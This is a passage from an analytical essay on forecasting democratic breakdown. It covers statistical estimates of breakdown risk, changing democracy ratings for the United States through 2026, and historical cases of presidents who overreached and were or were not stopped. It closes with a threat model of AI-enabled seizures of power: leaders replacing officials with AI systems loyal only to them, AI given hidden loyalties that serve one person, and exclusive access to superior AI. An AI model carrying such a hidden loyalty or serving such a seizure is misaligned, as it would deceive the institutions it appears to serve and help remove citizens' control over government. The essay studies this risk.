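The 0.2% bound is an upper limit. A hazard that high would produce a record with no breakdowns only 5% of the time, while the 0.04% that Treisman estimates for the United States would do so 55% of the time, so the record favours his figure over the bound by eleven to one. But his figure could not have come from this record alone, because lowering the bound to 0.04% would take 7,500 country-years without a breakdown, or thirty countries observed for 250 years each. His model has to project from poorer and younger democracies, where most breakdowns have happened. On Polity's measure, 73% of them were in countries with less than twenty years of democracy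 and an income below $10,000.

Laplace's rule, which Russell's chicken used to predict its next meal, gives a best guess instead of a bound. After *n* country-years without a breakdown, the chance of one in the next country-year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of at least one in the next *m* is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

| Independent country-years, no breakdowns | Upper bound, yearly | Upper bound, thirty years | Laplace, yearly | Laplace, thirty years |
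|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 1.2% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 5.8% | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% | 0.33% | 9.1% |

Laplace's rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the data, every annual hazard from 0 to 100% was equally likely. This is an odd assumption for democracies because it implies an average hazard of 50% a year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to hazards near 0 and 100% and roughly halves the Laplace figures. Even after 1,500 observations, the best guess still changes by a factor of about two depending on the starting assumption.

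A single breakdown would also raise the upper bound for 1,500 country-years from 0.2% to about 0.32% a year, and Laplace's thirty-year figure from 2.0% to 3.9%. Whether one disputed case is counted can therefore affect the estimates as much as decades without a breakdown.

The rule of three also gives too low a bound if researchers choose the threshold after seeing the failures. Przeworski and Limongi counted 736 years of democracy, with no breakdowns, above the income at which Argentina's democracy fell. The rule would put the upper bound at 0.4% a year. But they chose that income because Argentina was the richest democracy to fail, so there could be no breakdowns above it.

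### How many of the cases are separate

Both rules treat each country-year as a separate trial, like a coin toss, but consecutive years in the same country share most of their conditions. Norway had the same constitution and allies in 1996 as in 1995, and much the same army. If those conditions made a breakdown impossible in 1995, democracy's survival in 1996 adds very little information.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem. If *n* observations come in groups of *m*, and observations in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size is

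*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose the 1,500 country-years come from thirty countries observed for fifty years each. A correlation of just 0.08 between years in the same country would cut the effective sample to about 300. Without any new breakdowns in the data, the upper bound would then rise from 0.2% to 1% a year, and from 5.8% to 26% over thirty years.

A forecaster can't measure *ρ* from a record without any breakdowns, because the outcome never varies, and has to judge it from the conditions the countries faced. If democracies fall mainly during depressions or after disputed elections, the number of such crises matters more than the number of years. Outcomes are also correlated between countries. Polity records the end of democracy in Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway in 1940, all because of one war. Advanced AI could be a shared shock of this kind, because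 it would probably reach all rich democracies within a few years.

Treisman partly allows for dependence between observations by clustering his standard errors on each unbroken spell of democracy. This makes the margins of error around his coefficients more realistic, but it doesn't change the estimated hazard or account for dangers that many countries face at once.

### How democracies end

Even a large sample of separate cases would mislead a forecaster if the process behind them had changed. For example, coups now end far fewer democracies than they used to, which is a well-documented change.

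Treisman classified 195 cases in which a country fell below Polity's threshold for democracy or lost Freedom House's "free" rating. He coded a case as a coup if armed or security forces used or threatened violence to help remove an elected government. He coded it as a takeover by the incumbent if an elected leader undermined democracy, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. The Lexical Index already had its own classification.

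In Treisman's list of Freedom House cases, coups caused 11 of the 30 losses of "free" status up to 1989, five of the 25 between 1990 and 2000, and one of the 24 between 2001 and 2020 (Mali in 2012). Polity and the Lexical Index also show breakdowns by coup becoming rarer than breakdowns by incumbents. Treisman attributes this to a sharp fall in coups and doesn't find that takeovers by incumbents have become unusually common.

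A forecaster who pools all the years can get both the size and the source of the risk wrong. Suppose the yearly risk from coups fell from 1% to 0.1% halfway through the record, while the risk from incumbents stayed at 0.5%. The average total risk would be 1.05% a year, but the current risk would be only 0.6%. Incumbents would account for less than half of the average but five-sixths of the current risk. The forecaster would overestimate the total risk, which is the opposite of the error Russell's chicken made.

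Treisman modelled coups and takeovers by incumbents separately, and his results give little sign that wealth protected democracies only from coups. If it had, the resilience argument would be weaker. On Polity's measure, doubling a country's income cuts the hazard of a coup by about 42% and the hazard of an incumbent takeover by about 33%. On the Lexical Index, income protects slightly more against incumbents than against coups, and on Freedom House's measure neither effect is statistically clear.

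The United States has no past democratic breakdowns, which lowers its estimated risk of a coup more than its estimated risk of a takeover by a sitting president. On Polity's measure, each past breakdown multiplies the hazard of a coup by about 12 but the hazard of an incumbent takeover by only 3.5.

The same models include a variable for the years after 1989. On all three measures, a country with the same income, growth and history had a lower hazard of a coup in those years and a higher hazard of an incumbent takeover. None of these differences is statistically clear by itself, but they fit the change in the raw counts.

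### Forecasting from 1999

The mix of democracies has also changed. The median income of the countries that Polity counts as democracies peaked at around $20,000 in 1981, fell below $10,000 in 1994 as poorer countries democratized, and had recovered to about $15,900 by 2018. An increase in breakdowns after 2000 might therefore mean only that there were more fragile democracies, not that democracy had become more fragile in any given kind of country.

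Treisman's forecasts from data up to 1999 distinguish between these possibilities. They use only each democracy's income and state capacity, so if more democracies failed between 2000 and 2018 than forecast, something else must have changed.

| Measure | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 |
| Freedom House, "free" status | 24 | 22 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 |

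The results for three of the four measures are impressive, and suggest that income and state capacity had much the same relation to breakdown after 1999 as before. V-Dem's figure is much too far off to be explained by chance. The forecast of 19 missed by 21, when it would usually miss by about four if failures were independent.

Treisman could largely correct the V-Dem forecast by adding economic growth and the country's previous democracy score, years of democracy and past breakdowns, which raised the prediction to 46. The same additions made the Freedom House forecast exactly right, but they made the Polity and Lexical Index models predict too many failures. A forecaster in 1999 wouldn't have known which model to trust for which measure, so the spread between the forecasts is a better guide to the uncertainty than the most accurate forecast.

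A correct total can also hide errors about individual countries. Treisman reports the probability that a model predicted a higher hazard for a country-year with a breakdown than for one without. This ranges from 0.76 for Polity to 0.82 for Freedom House and the Lexical Index, where guessing would score 0.5. These scores are respectable, but he concedes that income can't explain the failures of relatively rich democracies such as Russia and Malaysia.

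Even a tenfold error in the estimated hazard for the safest democracies would barely show in these totals. If the true hazard for the safest twenty were 0.4% a year instead of 0.04%, the expected number of failures over 19 years would rise by only about 1.4.

### The United States as a live test

For the safest democracies, much depends on what happens to individual countries. The United States is the most important of them, and raters have been lowering its democracy scores for a decade.

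Polity cut the American score from the maximum of 10 to 8 for 2016, mentioning partisan discourse and Donald Trump's combative campaign. It lowered the score to 7 in 2019 and to 5 in 2020, one point below its threshold for a democracy. Its reasons for the 2020 cut included a purge of officials considered disloyal, a forceful response to protests and attempts to undermine trust in elections.

Treisman objects that Polity had been far more lenient about worse conduct. It gave the United States full marks for constraints on the executive from 1947 to 1956, when the government screened five million federal workers for communist ties. It raised Mexico's score for constraints on the executive in 1988, when the ruling party probably stole an election. In 2020 it rated the American president as less constrained than it had rated Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's dictator. These comparisons make it hard to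 accept that American democracy ended in 2020, but they don't rule out some decline.

V-Dem's March 2026 downgrade of the United States from liberal to electoral democracy is milder and better documented. Among the component scores, legislative constraints on the president fell the most, from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025, their lowest level in over a century. Judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. According to V-Dem, a decline as large as the American one took over four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India.

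The scores for elections didn't fall in 2025, partly because V-Dem rates most aspects of elections only in years when a country holds one. The 2025 scores therefore still describe the 2024 elections, which the V-Dem Institute considers free and fair.

Other organizations have also found a decline. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers 1 July to 16 October 2026, rates one of eight areas of American democracy as stable, five (including elections) as under pressure, and two (government accountability and freedom of the media) as of serious concern. The American score on Freedom House's 100-point scale has fallen from 93 to 81 since 2005, still well within the range that normally earns a "free" rating. The *Global Democracy Report* (2026), published in September by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization, found that nearly half of its 30 indicators for the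 United States were at their lowest since its data began in 1975. These included judicial independence, freedom of the press and the effectiveness of the legislature.

These ratings share sources, so they don't count as several independent confirmations. International IDEA builds many of its indicators partly from V-Dem's data, and the experts behind all the ratings follow the same news. As with countries, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of raters.

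The elections of 3 November 2026 were a different kind of test, because their outcome didn't depend on expert ratings. Trump held rallies nearly every day for a month beforehand, but the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to the Associated Press story in MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). An early count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 220 seats in the House and 53 in the Senate, including two independents.

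The government had put the process under some strain. America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a newsletter's running assessment of risks to the vote, rated the danger as elevated on 23 October. Courts had blocked most of the federal government's moves by then, but the Justice Department was asking courts to hold back results in Alaska and Los Angeles County. The newsletter also explained that the vote would be hard to subvert because more than 10,000 jurisdictions run American elections, about 99% of voters leave a paper record, and every state audits its results. Trump alleged fraud after the vote, but courts and auditors found no irregularities, according to Crosscheck's *Trump's 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026).

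In *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that the vote had overcome attempts at subversion and improved the chances of fair elections in 2028. The first claim is easier to defend than the second. The result shows that a president's party could still lose a national election badly, but not that Congress will recover the powers it has ceded or that the next election will face the same pressures.

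### Why a downgrade is not a breakdown

In V-Dem's scheme, an electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, along with the freedoms of speech and association that make those elections meaningful. A liberal democracy also has effective checks on the executive, the rule of law and secure civil liberties. A country can stop being a liberal democracy and still be an electoral one. V-Dem counts a democratic breakdown only when a country becomes an autocracy.

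A country that loses its status as a liberal democracy can regain it or go on to become an autocracy. V-Dem recorded the loss of this status in Chile, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic in 2019–20, and now counts Chile and the Czech Republic as liberal democracies again. It lists Slovenia among countries that have newly begun to move towards autocracy, and Portugal as close to joining them. Hungary was a liberal democracy in 2000 and an autocracy by 2018.

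The V-Dem Institute reports that about 70% of recent episodes of democratic decline eventually reversed, often around the first election after the decline began. This is encouraging for the United States, but a reversal can come after democracy has already broken down. Among the ten countries now recovering, Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland reversed their decline while still democracies. In Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia, democracy broke down first, and Zambia has since returned to autocracy.

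In a commentary printed with the V-Dem Institute's report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the quality of the data but call the cut-offs between regime types arbitrary, because the underlying scores are continuous. They also object to inflated language and too little attention to uncertainty. A forecaster who accepts these criticisms should care more about how far the American score fell than about which cut-off it crossed.

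### Have the raters become harsher?

A country's democracy score can fall because the country has become less democratic or because the experts rating it have changed how they judge. Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised the second possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They collected indicators that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and whether leaders get around term limits, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade, even though expert ratings had been falling.

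Little and Meng considered two explanations for why expert ratings show a decline in democracy that simple indicators don't. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps after years of alarming news, and now give lower ratings for conduct they would once have overlooked. Or leaders may have moved to subtler methods that simple indicators don't capture. Little and Meng couldn't rule out a major decline that only experts can detect, but they thought the existing evidence didn't justify claiming one.

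Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of them from V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They questioned whether the supposedly objective indicators capture enough of what democracy means, and whether bias among experts explains the trend. In another reply, Michael Miller argued that the indicators work especially badly within democracies. This is plausible because an unpopular leader can lose an election after years of weakening the courts and the press.

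Another reply, *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024), looked for bias among experts who rate American democracy. It used 19 rounds of surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Experts who had worked for V-Dem, or who talked about the state of democracy on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than the others. This counts against the idea that a gloomy and vocal minority drives the ratings. But the study compared experts only with each other, so it couldn't rule out a shift in mood that affected all of them.

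All these papers appeared before the democratic decline in the United States in 2025, and some of the evidence for that decline doesn't depend on anyone's mood. The V-Dem Institute notes that the president fired inspectors general at at least 17 agencies and signed 225 executive orders in a year when Congress passed 49 laws. Experts still have to judge how much such things matter. The incumbent party's defeat in the November elections is similar evidence on the other side, since such defeats are a sign of democracy under Little and Meng's approach.

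Drift might also help explain why V-Dem recorded 40 failures after 1999 when Treisman's simple model predicted 19. The model's forecast was nearly perfect for the Lexical Index, which relies more on facts about elections. But this isn't strong evidence of drift, because adding growth and measures of fragility raised the V-Dem prediction without assuming that raters had become harsher.

### How the readings bear on resilience

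If Polity was right about 2020, a country with an estimated hazard of 0.04% lost its democracy, and the claim that rich, old democracies don't break down is false. Allowing for that possibility changes an estimate based on a simple count only slightly. A forecaster with 1,500 country-years who gives Polity's verdict a 10% chance of being right would raise Laplace's thirty-year estimate from 2.0% to about 2.2%. Polity being right would damage the model more, because an event with an estimated probability near zero would have happened in the country people most want to use the model for.

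If V-Dem is right, the United States still hasn't added a breakdown to the record, but it is closer to the threshold than it was in 2018. This affects the forecast more than Polity's assessment does. In Treisman's V-Dem model, the fall in the electoral score alone raises the thirty-year risk from about 2% to about 7%. The downgrade also shows that long experience of democracy didn't prevent a rapid loss of checks on the president, which is another reason to trust the record less on gradual takeovers than on coups.

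Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt go further than V-Dem and say that the country came under authoritarian government in 2025. The November result doesn't settle whether they were right, because the regimes they have in mind hold real but unfair elections, which the opposition sometimes wins. If they were right, the resilience argument would have to be that rich, old democracies recover quickly, rather than that they don't break down. Quick recovery offers less protection against an AI-enabled seizure of power if a plotter needs only a short period of control to make the seizure permanent.

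If raters have become stricter, part of the measured American decline isn't real, and the resilience argument looks stronger. But its defenders couldn't then use the same ratings uncorrected to show how safe the country is, because the earlier ratings may have been too generous. Better evidence would be plain facts such as who lost an election and whether the winners took office. For the 2026 elections, we won't know whether the winners took office until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

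## Presidents who overreached and were stopped

Several American presidents tried to take more power than they had and failed. Breakdown rates and democracy ratings give little information about these attempts. To judge whether the same obstacles would stop a plotter with powerful AI, a forecaster needs to know who refused to go along and why their refusal worked.

An overreaching president can be stopped by a rule, such as a statute that a court applies against the president, by a rival with independent power who would lose by giving way, or by a subordinate who won't carry out an order. Replacing staff with obedient machines would directly remove only the last of these obstacles.

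### Roosevelt, Truman and Nixon

By early 1937 the Supreme Court had struck down much of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint up to six more justices, one for each sitting justice over seventy who didn't retire. The Constitution doesn't fix the Court's size, so this was a legal way to weaken a check on his power. He had just won 46 of the 48 states, and his party held more than three-quarters of the seats in both chambers. The Senate still voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it.

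The Senate, a rival institution, stopped Roosevelt's 1937 bill to enlarge the Supreme Court, and much of the resistance came from his own party. Many senators didn't want a president who already dominated Congress to control the Court too, and the bill looked less urgent once the justices began upholding New Deal laws that spring. Obedient staff wouldn't have helped Roosevelt, because he needed senators' votes. Ordinary vacancies still let him fill seven of the nine seats by 1943.

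In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The secretary obeyed, the companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to seize them. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed every justice. Truman thought the decision was wrong but returned the mills at once, and the strike he had feared lasted seven weeks. The check in this case was a rule, and it depended on Truman's compliance because the Court had no means of taking the mills back itself.

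All three kinds of check helped bring down Richard Nixon. In 1972 the head of the tax service refused to investigate a list of political opponents that Nixon's aides had given him. In October 1973 Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was seeking White House tapes about the Watergate burglary. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening.

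The two refusals delayed the order by only a few hours, but they showed the whole country that something was wrong. After the outcry, the administration appointed a new prosecutor and the House began to consider impeachment. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that Nixon had to hand over the tapes. He had appointed three of the eight justices. One tape showed him trying to obstruct the investigation six days after the burglary. Republican leaders in Congress then told him that his support had collapsed, and he resigned.

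It is hard to say whether Nixon would have stayed in office if his staff had been fully obedient. The Court and Congress could have acted without Richardson's refusal, but they would have had less warning. A subordinate's refusal can matter even when someone else carries out the order, because it alerts people outside the government, and an obedient AI in Richardson's place would not have alerted anyone.

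### The 2020 election

Donald Trump's attempt to stay in office after losing the 2020 election came closer to a seizure of power. He urged Republican governors and state legislatures to override the vote in states he had narrowly lost, but they disregarded him. He phoned Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, and asked him to "find" more votes, but Raffensperger refused and made the call public. Trump and his allies lost nearly all of their approximately sixty lawsuits. On 6 January 2021 Vice President Mike Pence declined to reject electoral votes from states Joe Biden had won. A crowd stormed the Capitol, but Congress certified the result once the building was clear. The political scientists Robert Lieberman and Suzanne Mettler call this a failed self-coup in *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context*.

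Trump's subordinates refused too. On 3 January Trump considered making Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general. Clark wanted the Justice Department to tell Georgia's leaders that it had identified serious concerns about the election and that they should call the legislature into session. The department's other leaders said they would resign if Trump appointed him, and Trump backed down.

Pence and Raffensperger are harder to classify. Both were Republicans who had wanted Trump to win, so they weren't rivals in the usual sense, and Trump couldn't dismiss either of them. The law gave each of them a task, and they did it. Their refusals are best counted as examples of rules stopping a president, though rules of this kind depend on the officeholder's willingness to follow them.

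Grofman (2022), in *Prospects for Democratic Breakdown in the United States*, was more shocked by the votes inside the Capitol than by the riot. In the House, 121 Republicans voted to reject Arizona's result and 138 voted to reject Pennsylvania's, which was as many as 69% of the party's members there. Grofman concedes that some may have done so only because they knew they would lose, but he suspects the share would have been higher if Republicans had held the majority. Nobody can test either possibility, but the votes were harmless because Democrats, who had every reason to oppose them, controlled the House.

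### The courts since 2025

Trump's second term has brought many more tests. In 2025 he imposed tariffs on almost every trading partner under a law that lets presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the law doesn't authorize tariffs. The majority distinguished regulating imports from taxing them, a power the Constitution leaves to Congress, according to *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The ruling came about ten months after Trump announced the broadest of these tariffs. It left him other tariff laws to use, such as the Trade Act of 1974, the basis for duties on many Chinese goods (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

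In October 2025 Trump took control of 300 members of the Illinois National Guard, a state force that presidents can call into federal service, and sent Texas Guard members to Chicago as well. He wanted them to protect immigration officers and federal buildings. The statute he relied on applies when a president can't execute the laws with "the regular forces". In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court decided that this phrase probably means the military. The military may not normally enforce the law inside the country, so Trump first had to show that he had authority to use it that way. He hadn't shown this, so the deployment remained on hold.

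The vote was again 6–3, the online law journal Just Security reports, and one of the six was Brett Kavanaugh, a Trump appointee who agreed on narrower grounds. Kavanaugh noted that the ruling left the president two other ways to deploy troops. One is the Insurrection Act, which allows a president to use them against rebellion and some kinds of unrest. The other is a power presidents have long claimed, to use regular soldiers to protect federal property. He thought the ruling might lead the president to use regular soldiers more.

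It is still unclear how firmly courts would police a president's use of the Insurrection Act. In *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, Braver (2026) argues that courts must consider the statute's history when deciding whether to defer to a president who invokes it.

The speed of a ruling matters as much as the law. A judge halted the Chicago deployment within days. But Trump's deployment of 4,000 California Guard troops to Los Angeles began in June 2025, and an appeals court did not rule it unlawful until October 2026, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* (2026). Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, considers the decision important for judicial review of emergency powers. The decision may well restrain the next deployment, but a ruling that takes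 sixteen months can't stop an abrupt seizure of power. In Washington, an appeals court was still hearing arguments about the legality of the Guard deployment more than a year after troops began patrolling, as Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026) reports.

The Supreme Court also rejected Trump's order to end birthright citizenship and, for now, blocked him from firing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. But it gave him more power over the rest of the executive branch in June 2026, when it overturned a 1935 precedent and let presidents fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Trump had removed two commissioners because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but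 Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the ruling broadly expands presidents' power to shape the leadership of independent agencies.

One commentator quoted in ABC News' *Despite losses for Trump, Supreme Court enhanced presidential power* (2026) sees a consistent principle in the Court's rulings, which give the president more control over his own branch but less power against Congress. If so, the Court has strengthened a legal limit on the president while weakening protections for his subordinates. If a president can replace officials who refuse his orders with people who will follow them, he doesn't need AI to get around those refusals.

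Steve Vladeck, a law professor, has a less flattering interpretation in Axios' *The Supreme Court hands Trump — and itself — more power* (2026). He thinks the Court mostly rules in its own favor, at the expense of Congress, lower courts and occasionally the president. That would make it partly a rival for power as well as an enforcer of rules. Self-interest could make the Court a more dependable obstacle when its own power is at stake than when only somebody else's is.

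The table sorts these episodes and adds a rough judgement about what would have happened if every subordinate had done as the president wished.

| Attempt | Who refused | Kind of check | Result with fully obedient staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court plan, 1937 | Senate | Rival | Same |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Supreme Court | Rule | Same |
| Watergate, 1972–74 | Officials, Supreme Court, Congress | All three | Uncertain |
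| Overturning the 2020 election | State officials, judges, Pence, the House majority, Justice Department | All three | Probably the same, but less certain |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025–26 | Supreme Court | Rule | Same |
| Guard in Chicago, 2025 | Courts | Rule | Same |
| Citizenship order and Federal Reserve dismissal, 2025–26 | Supreme Court | Rule | Same |

Rules and rivals were enough to stop presidents in disputes over policy. Subordinates mattered most in Watergate, when Nixon was trying to escape an investigation, and after the 2020 election, when Trump was trying to keep an office he had lost. These two episodes most resemble a seizure of power.

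### Overreach that nobody stopped

A list of presidents who were stopped can't show how often presidents succeed in overreaching. Abraham Lincoln succeeded in 1861, when he let the army suspend habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a judge review their detention. Soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland secessionist, and the general holding him refused Chief Justice Roger Taney's order to bring him to court, citing the president's authority. Taney then wrote that only Congress could suspend the right, but Lincoln continued the suspensions, which Congress didn't clearly authorize until 1863.

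Taney, like the justices in 1952, told a president that he lacked a power, but Lincoln didn't comply, and his soldiers obeyed him instead of the judge. So when a president defies a court, whether a rule holds can depend on whether armed subordinates follow him. Obedient machines could therefore weaken rules as well, even if no law changed.

Lincoln's case also shows that overreach does not always end in a seizure of power. He faced a real rebellion, and he held the 1864 election on schedule even though he expected for a time to lose.

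In 1942 Roosevelt authorized the army to remove people from military zones on the West Coast. The government confined about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. No check on the president stopped the removal. The attorney general thought it unnecessary but gave way, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. No powerful rival stood to lose anything, because the victims were a small and unpopular minority. The government didn't need new technology or a loyal private force to do any of this.

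The clearest case of a successful coup in the United States happened in Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898. A coalition of Black Republicans and mostly white Populists had won control of the state in the previous elections, and Wilmington had a biracial city government. White Democrats organized armed groups to keep Black voters from the polls. On 10 November, two days after the state election, about 2,000 armed men burned down the office of the city's Black-owned newspaper and killed residents of Black neighbourhoods. Lieberman and Mettler estimate that hundreds died, although other estimates are lower. By evening the attackers had forced the city's government to resign at gunpoint and installed their own.

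Democrats then changed the state constitution to require poll taxes and literacy tests, which kept almost all Black citizens and many poor white ones from voting for nearly seventy years. Other Southern states did much the same with less open violence, and the region came under one-party rule.

There were rules against all this, including a constitutional amendment that barred racial discrimination in voting. But in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled against a Black voter from Alabama, partly because it doubted that it could enforce an order against a determined white population. A rival's self-interest protects democracy only while the rival needs what the plotters are taking. The obvious rival here was the national Republican Party, which lost interest once it could win elections without the South.

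These events barely appear in national datasets. The count that makes American democracy 219 years old in 2018 continues through them without interruption. A forecaster who cites that long survival should add that, for much of that time, millions of Americans lived under governments they had no real chance to vote out.

### Why some presidents met more resistance

Lieberman and Mettler try to explain why some crises ended better than others by looking for their four threats to democracy in six periods, including the present. In the 1790s they find only polarization, which alone nearly destroyed the new republic. Militias on both sides stood ready during the deadlocked election of 1800. The 1850s and 1890s had every threat except executive aggrandizement, and the results were civil war and mass disenfranchisement. The 1930s and 1970s had only executive aggrandizement. They argue that since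 the 2010s all four have been present for the first time.

If this is right, the best-known successes are less reassuring than they look. Polarization was low when Democratic senators defied Roosevelt and when Republicans abandoned Nixon, and Lieberman and Mettler think this helped Congress contain Nixon. Today, members of the president's party have more reason to fear their own primary voters than to fear the other party. Eight of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump in 2021 were out of Congress two years later.

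But six periods are very few, and the same scholars chose the periods, defined the threats and judged the outcomes. They also caution that the threats needn't simply add up. *Trump and the Crisis of Liberal Democracy*, an essay from Trump's first term, similarly argues that a new combination of familiar conditions sets the present apart from earlier crises. That may be true, but any period's combination of conditions is unique if described in enough detail. The more specific point about party loyalty is stronger, because it identifies a check that worked in 1937 and 1974 and explains why it might not work now.

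It applies to some checks more than others. Federal judges don't face primary voters, and Trump's own appointees voted against him in the Chicago case.

### Breakdown through the states

Grofman accepts the common American view that the states can defend against a tyrannical president, but he argues that democracy can also fail through them without anyone capturing the national government. States run elections, draw most of the electoral districts and decide how to choose presidential electors. When he wrote, Republicans fully controlled the drawing of 184 House districts and Democrats 72, excluding states with a single seat.

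He sets out one route to breakdown in six steps:

1. A state legislature takes over a county's election administration.
2. The legislature or governor hires a partisan firm to recount the votes.
3. The recount reverses a Democratic win.
4. The legislature makes the recount official.
5. The state's highest court declines to intervene.
6. The US Supreme Court also declines.

Grofman applies what he calls the Anna Karenina principle, which is that a plan with several necessary steps fails if any one of them fails. If each of six steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the plan would have a 1.6% chance. But six barriers give much less protection than they appear to if one cause can remove them all. If the same party controlled most of the institutions involved, for example, the first step might have a 50% chance and each later step a 90% chance, and the plan would then have a 30% chance.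 (Both sets of numbers are invented.)

No state legislature reversed a presidential result in this way in 2024, but Trump won that election, so Republican legislatures had little reason to try. The 2026 House elections are better evidence that partisan maps have limits, since the Democrats won the chamber. State-level erosion still continues. According to the public radio station WMRA (2026), the Supreme Court this year essentially gutted what remained of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and several Southern states began redrawing congressional maps to weaken or eliminate majority-Black districts. These changes are far milder than the disenfranchisement of the 1890s, but the ruling removes one of the rules that ended that disenfranchisement.

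Someone who used AI to seize the federal government would still have to deal with fifty state governments that he didn't appoint. He would face fewer opponents if he wanted only one state, or only enough states to decide a presidential election.

### How to read a near miss

People draw opposite lessons from 2020. Some say that the system worked, and others that it almost failed. Both can be right, because a near miss provides two pieces of evidence. Somebody made an attempt, and the barrier held. If *a* is the chance of an attempt and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the risk is

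*a* × *s*

A failed attempt should raise the estimate of *a* and lower the estimate of *s*. The total could rise or fall, depending on whether the attempt or its failure was more surprising.

Before 2020, ten sitting presidents had lost a general election, and none had tried to overturn the result. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next loser would try. With no past attempts to learn from, the same rule gives an even chance that an attempt would succeed, so the risk of a successful attempt after each such defeat is about 4.2%. If Trump had conceded, that estimate would have fallen to 3.8%. Because he tried and failed, the estimated chance of an attempt rises to 2 in 13 and the estimated chance that one succeeds falls to 1 in 3. The estimated risk should therefore rise to 5.1%, even though the attempt failed.

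An even chance of success is surely too pessimistic a starting point for the United States. But a forecaster who trusted the barriers more should raise the overall estimate by a larger proportion. Suppose the forecaster started with a 10% chance of success, based on evidence about as strong as one success in ten earlier attempts. The failure in 2020 lowers that only to 9%, while the estimate of *a* nearly doubles as before, so the total rises from 0.8% to 1.4%. This forecaster already expected the barriers to hold, and learned mainly that a president would test them.

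A near miss should lower the estimated risk when people expected the attempt but doubted that the barrier would hold. By late 2025 people already expected Trump to test the limits of his powers, so the rulings against him were mainly evidence about the courts. A forecaster might have thought it equally likely that the courts would give way in 10% of such tests or in 60%, an average of 35%. That average would fall to 25% after one ruling against the president and to 14% after three. This reasoning applies only to similar tests, so a ruling that strikes down a tariff is no evidence of what would happen if a president ignored the Court, as Lincoln did.

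A forecaster should be more reassured when a president could have succeeded only if many people in different positions had each given way than when a single refusal stopped him. Trump needed to overturn the results in at least three states to stay in office, so changing Georgia's alone wouldn't have been enough, and that route failed by a wide margin. The margin looks narrower on the route through Pence, which depended first on him, although the House and the courts would also have had a say.

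The barrier to overturning a presidential election may have changed since January 6, 2021. In *How Four Historic Threats to Democracy Fueled the January 6, 2021 Attack*, a statement to the committee investigating the attack, Mettler and Lieberman (2022) urged Congress to fix the ambiguous law on counting electoral votes. Congress did so later that year. The new law makes clear that the vice president's role is ceremonial, and an objection now needs the support of a fifth of each chamber instead of one member from each.

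Other changes weakened the safeguards. Georgia took away the secretary of state's vote on its elections board. Grofman had expected arrests and convictions to deal with the storming of the Capitol, but in January 2025 Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over it. Although the legal barrier in Congress is stronger than in 2021, people who help with another attempt have less reason to fear punishment.

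The 2020 attempt and the refusals it met don't apply equally to an AI-enabled seizure. The attempt shows that an American president may try to keep power after losing an election, and that remains true whatever tools the next one has. The refusals by state officials and judges still matter a good deal, because a president can't replace those people with AI systems he controls. The refusals at the Justice Department matter much less. A forecaster who thinks subordinates stopped an attempt, but expects the next plotter not to need them, should raise the estimate of *a* without a matching reduction in *s*.

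## Features of an AI seizure that the historical record lacks

Forethought names three risk factors that no past plotter could exploit. Leaders could replace the people in an army or a government with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. Somebody could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve an institution while working for one person. A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The two kinds of loyalty matter mainly once armies and governments rely on AI, but sole access could be dangerous before then.

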